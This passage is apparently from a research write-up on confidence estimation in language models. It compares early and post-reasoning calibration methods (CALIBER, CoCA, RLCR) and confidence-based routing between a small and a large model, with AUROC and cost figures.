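The 30B model's early estimates were nearly useless because they averaged between 88% and 94% on every test, for both right and wrong answers, even on SimpleQA, where almost all its answers were wrong. Its warmup was short and the following stage was long, so the early estimates may have collapsed again once the other rewards dominated training. The model's good final calibration is therefore unlikely to come from an informative early estimate, and the main results don't show that CALIBER produces two good estimates at that size.

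### Uses for an early estimate

Confidence stated after reasoning helps in deciding whether to trust an answer, but the model has already done the computation by then. An estimate stated before reasoning can help software decide whether to attempt the question, search for documents first, send the question to a stronger model, or allow more reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that on mathematics, CoCA used about 10 tokens to produce a confidence estimate, compared with about 840 for RLCR and 9,500 for a majority vote among several answers. CoCA's early estimate was often nearly as good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.86 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.91 and 0.66 for RLCR. A model trained this way can apparently learn to recognize hard questions well enough to make up for estimating its confidence before it answers.

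Zhang and colleagues' system uses confidence to route questions between two models. A 7-billion-parameter model answers first and passes the question to a 32-billion-parameter model if its confidence is too low. Compared with always using the large model, this cut costs by 21.5% on unfamiliar mathematics tests and 16.8% on other subjects, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On the hard problems most like its training data, it saved only 6.7%. The small model sent 60% of those problems to the large model, and each discarded attempt cost about a quarter as much as an answer from the large model. If the small model had decided before attempting these problems, and decided equally well, the system could have saved roughly another 15% of the large model's cost.

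Zhang and colleagues also trained a router to estimate the small model's chance of success from the question alone. The router predicted success less well than the small model's confidence after answering, with an average AUROC of 0.56 against 0.72 across all the tests. Using the router cut costs by about half, but accuracy fell by 5 to 7.5 points.

Choosing a reasoning budget or deciding whether to search requires the model to estimate its chance of success under each option. A single estimate of 20% could mean that a calculation needs more steps or that the model never learned a fact, and a larger budget is likely to help only with the calculation. CoCA and CALIBER train the early estimate on success under the training conditions, so it doesn't show how much a larger budget or a search would help.
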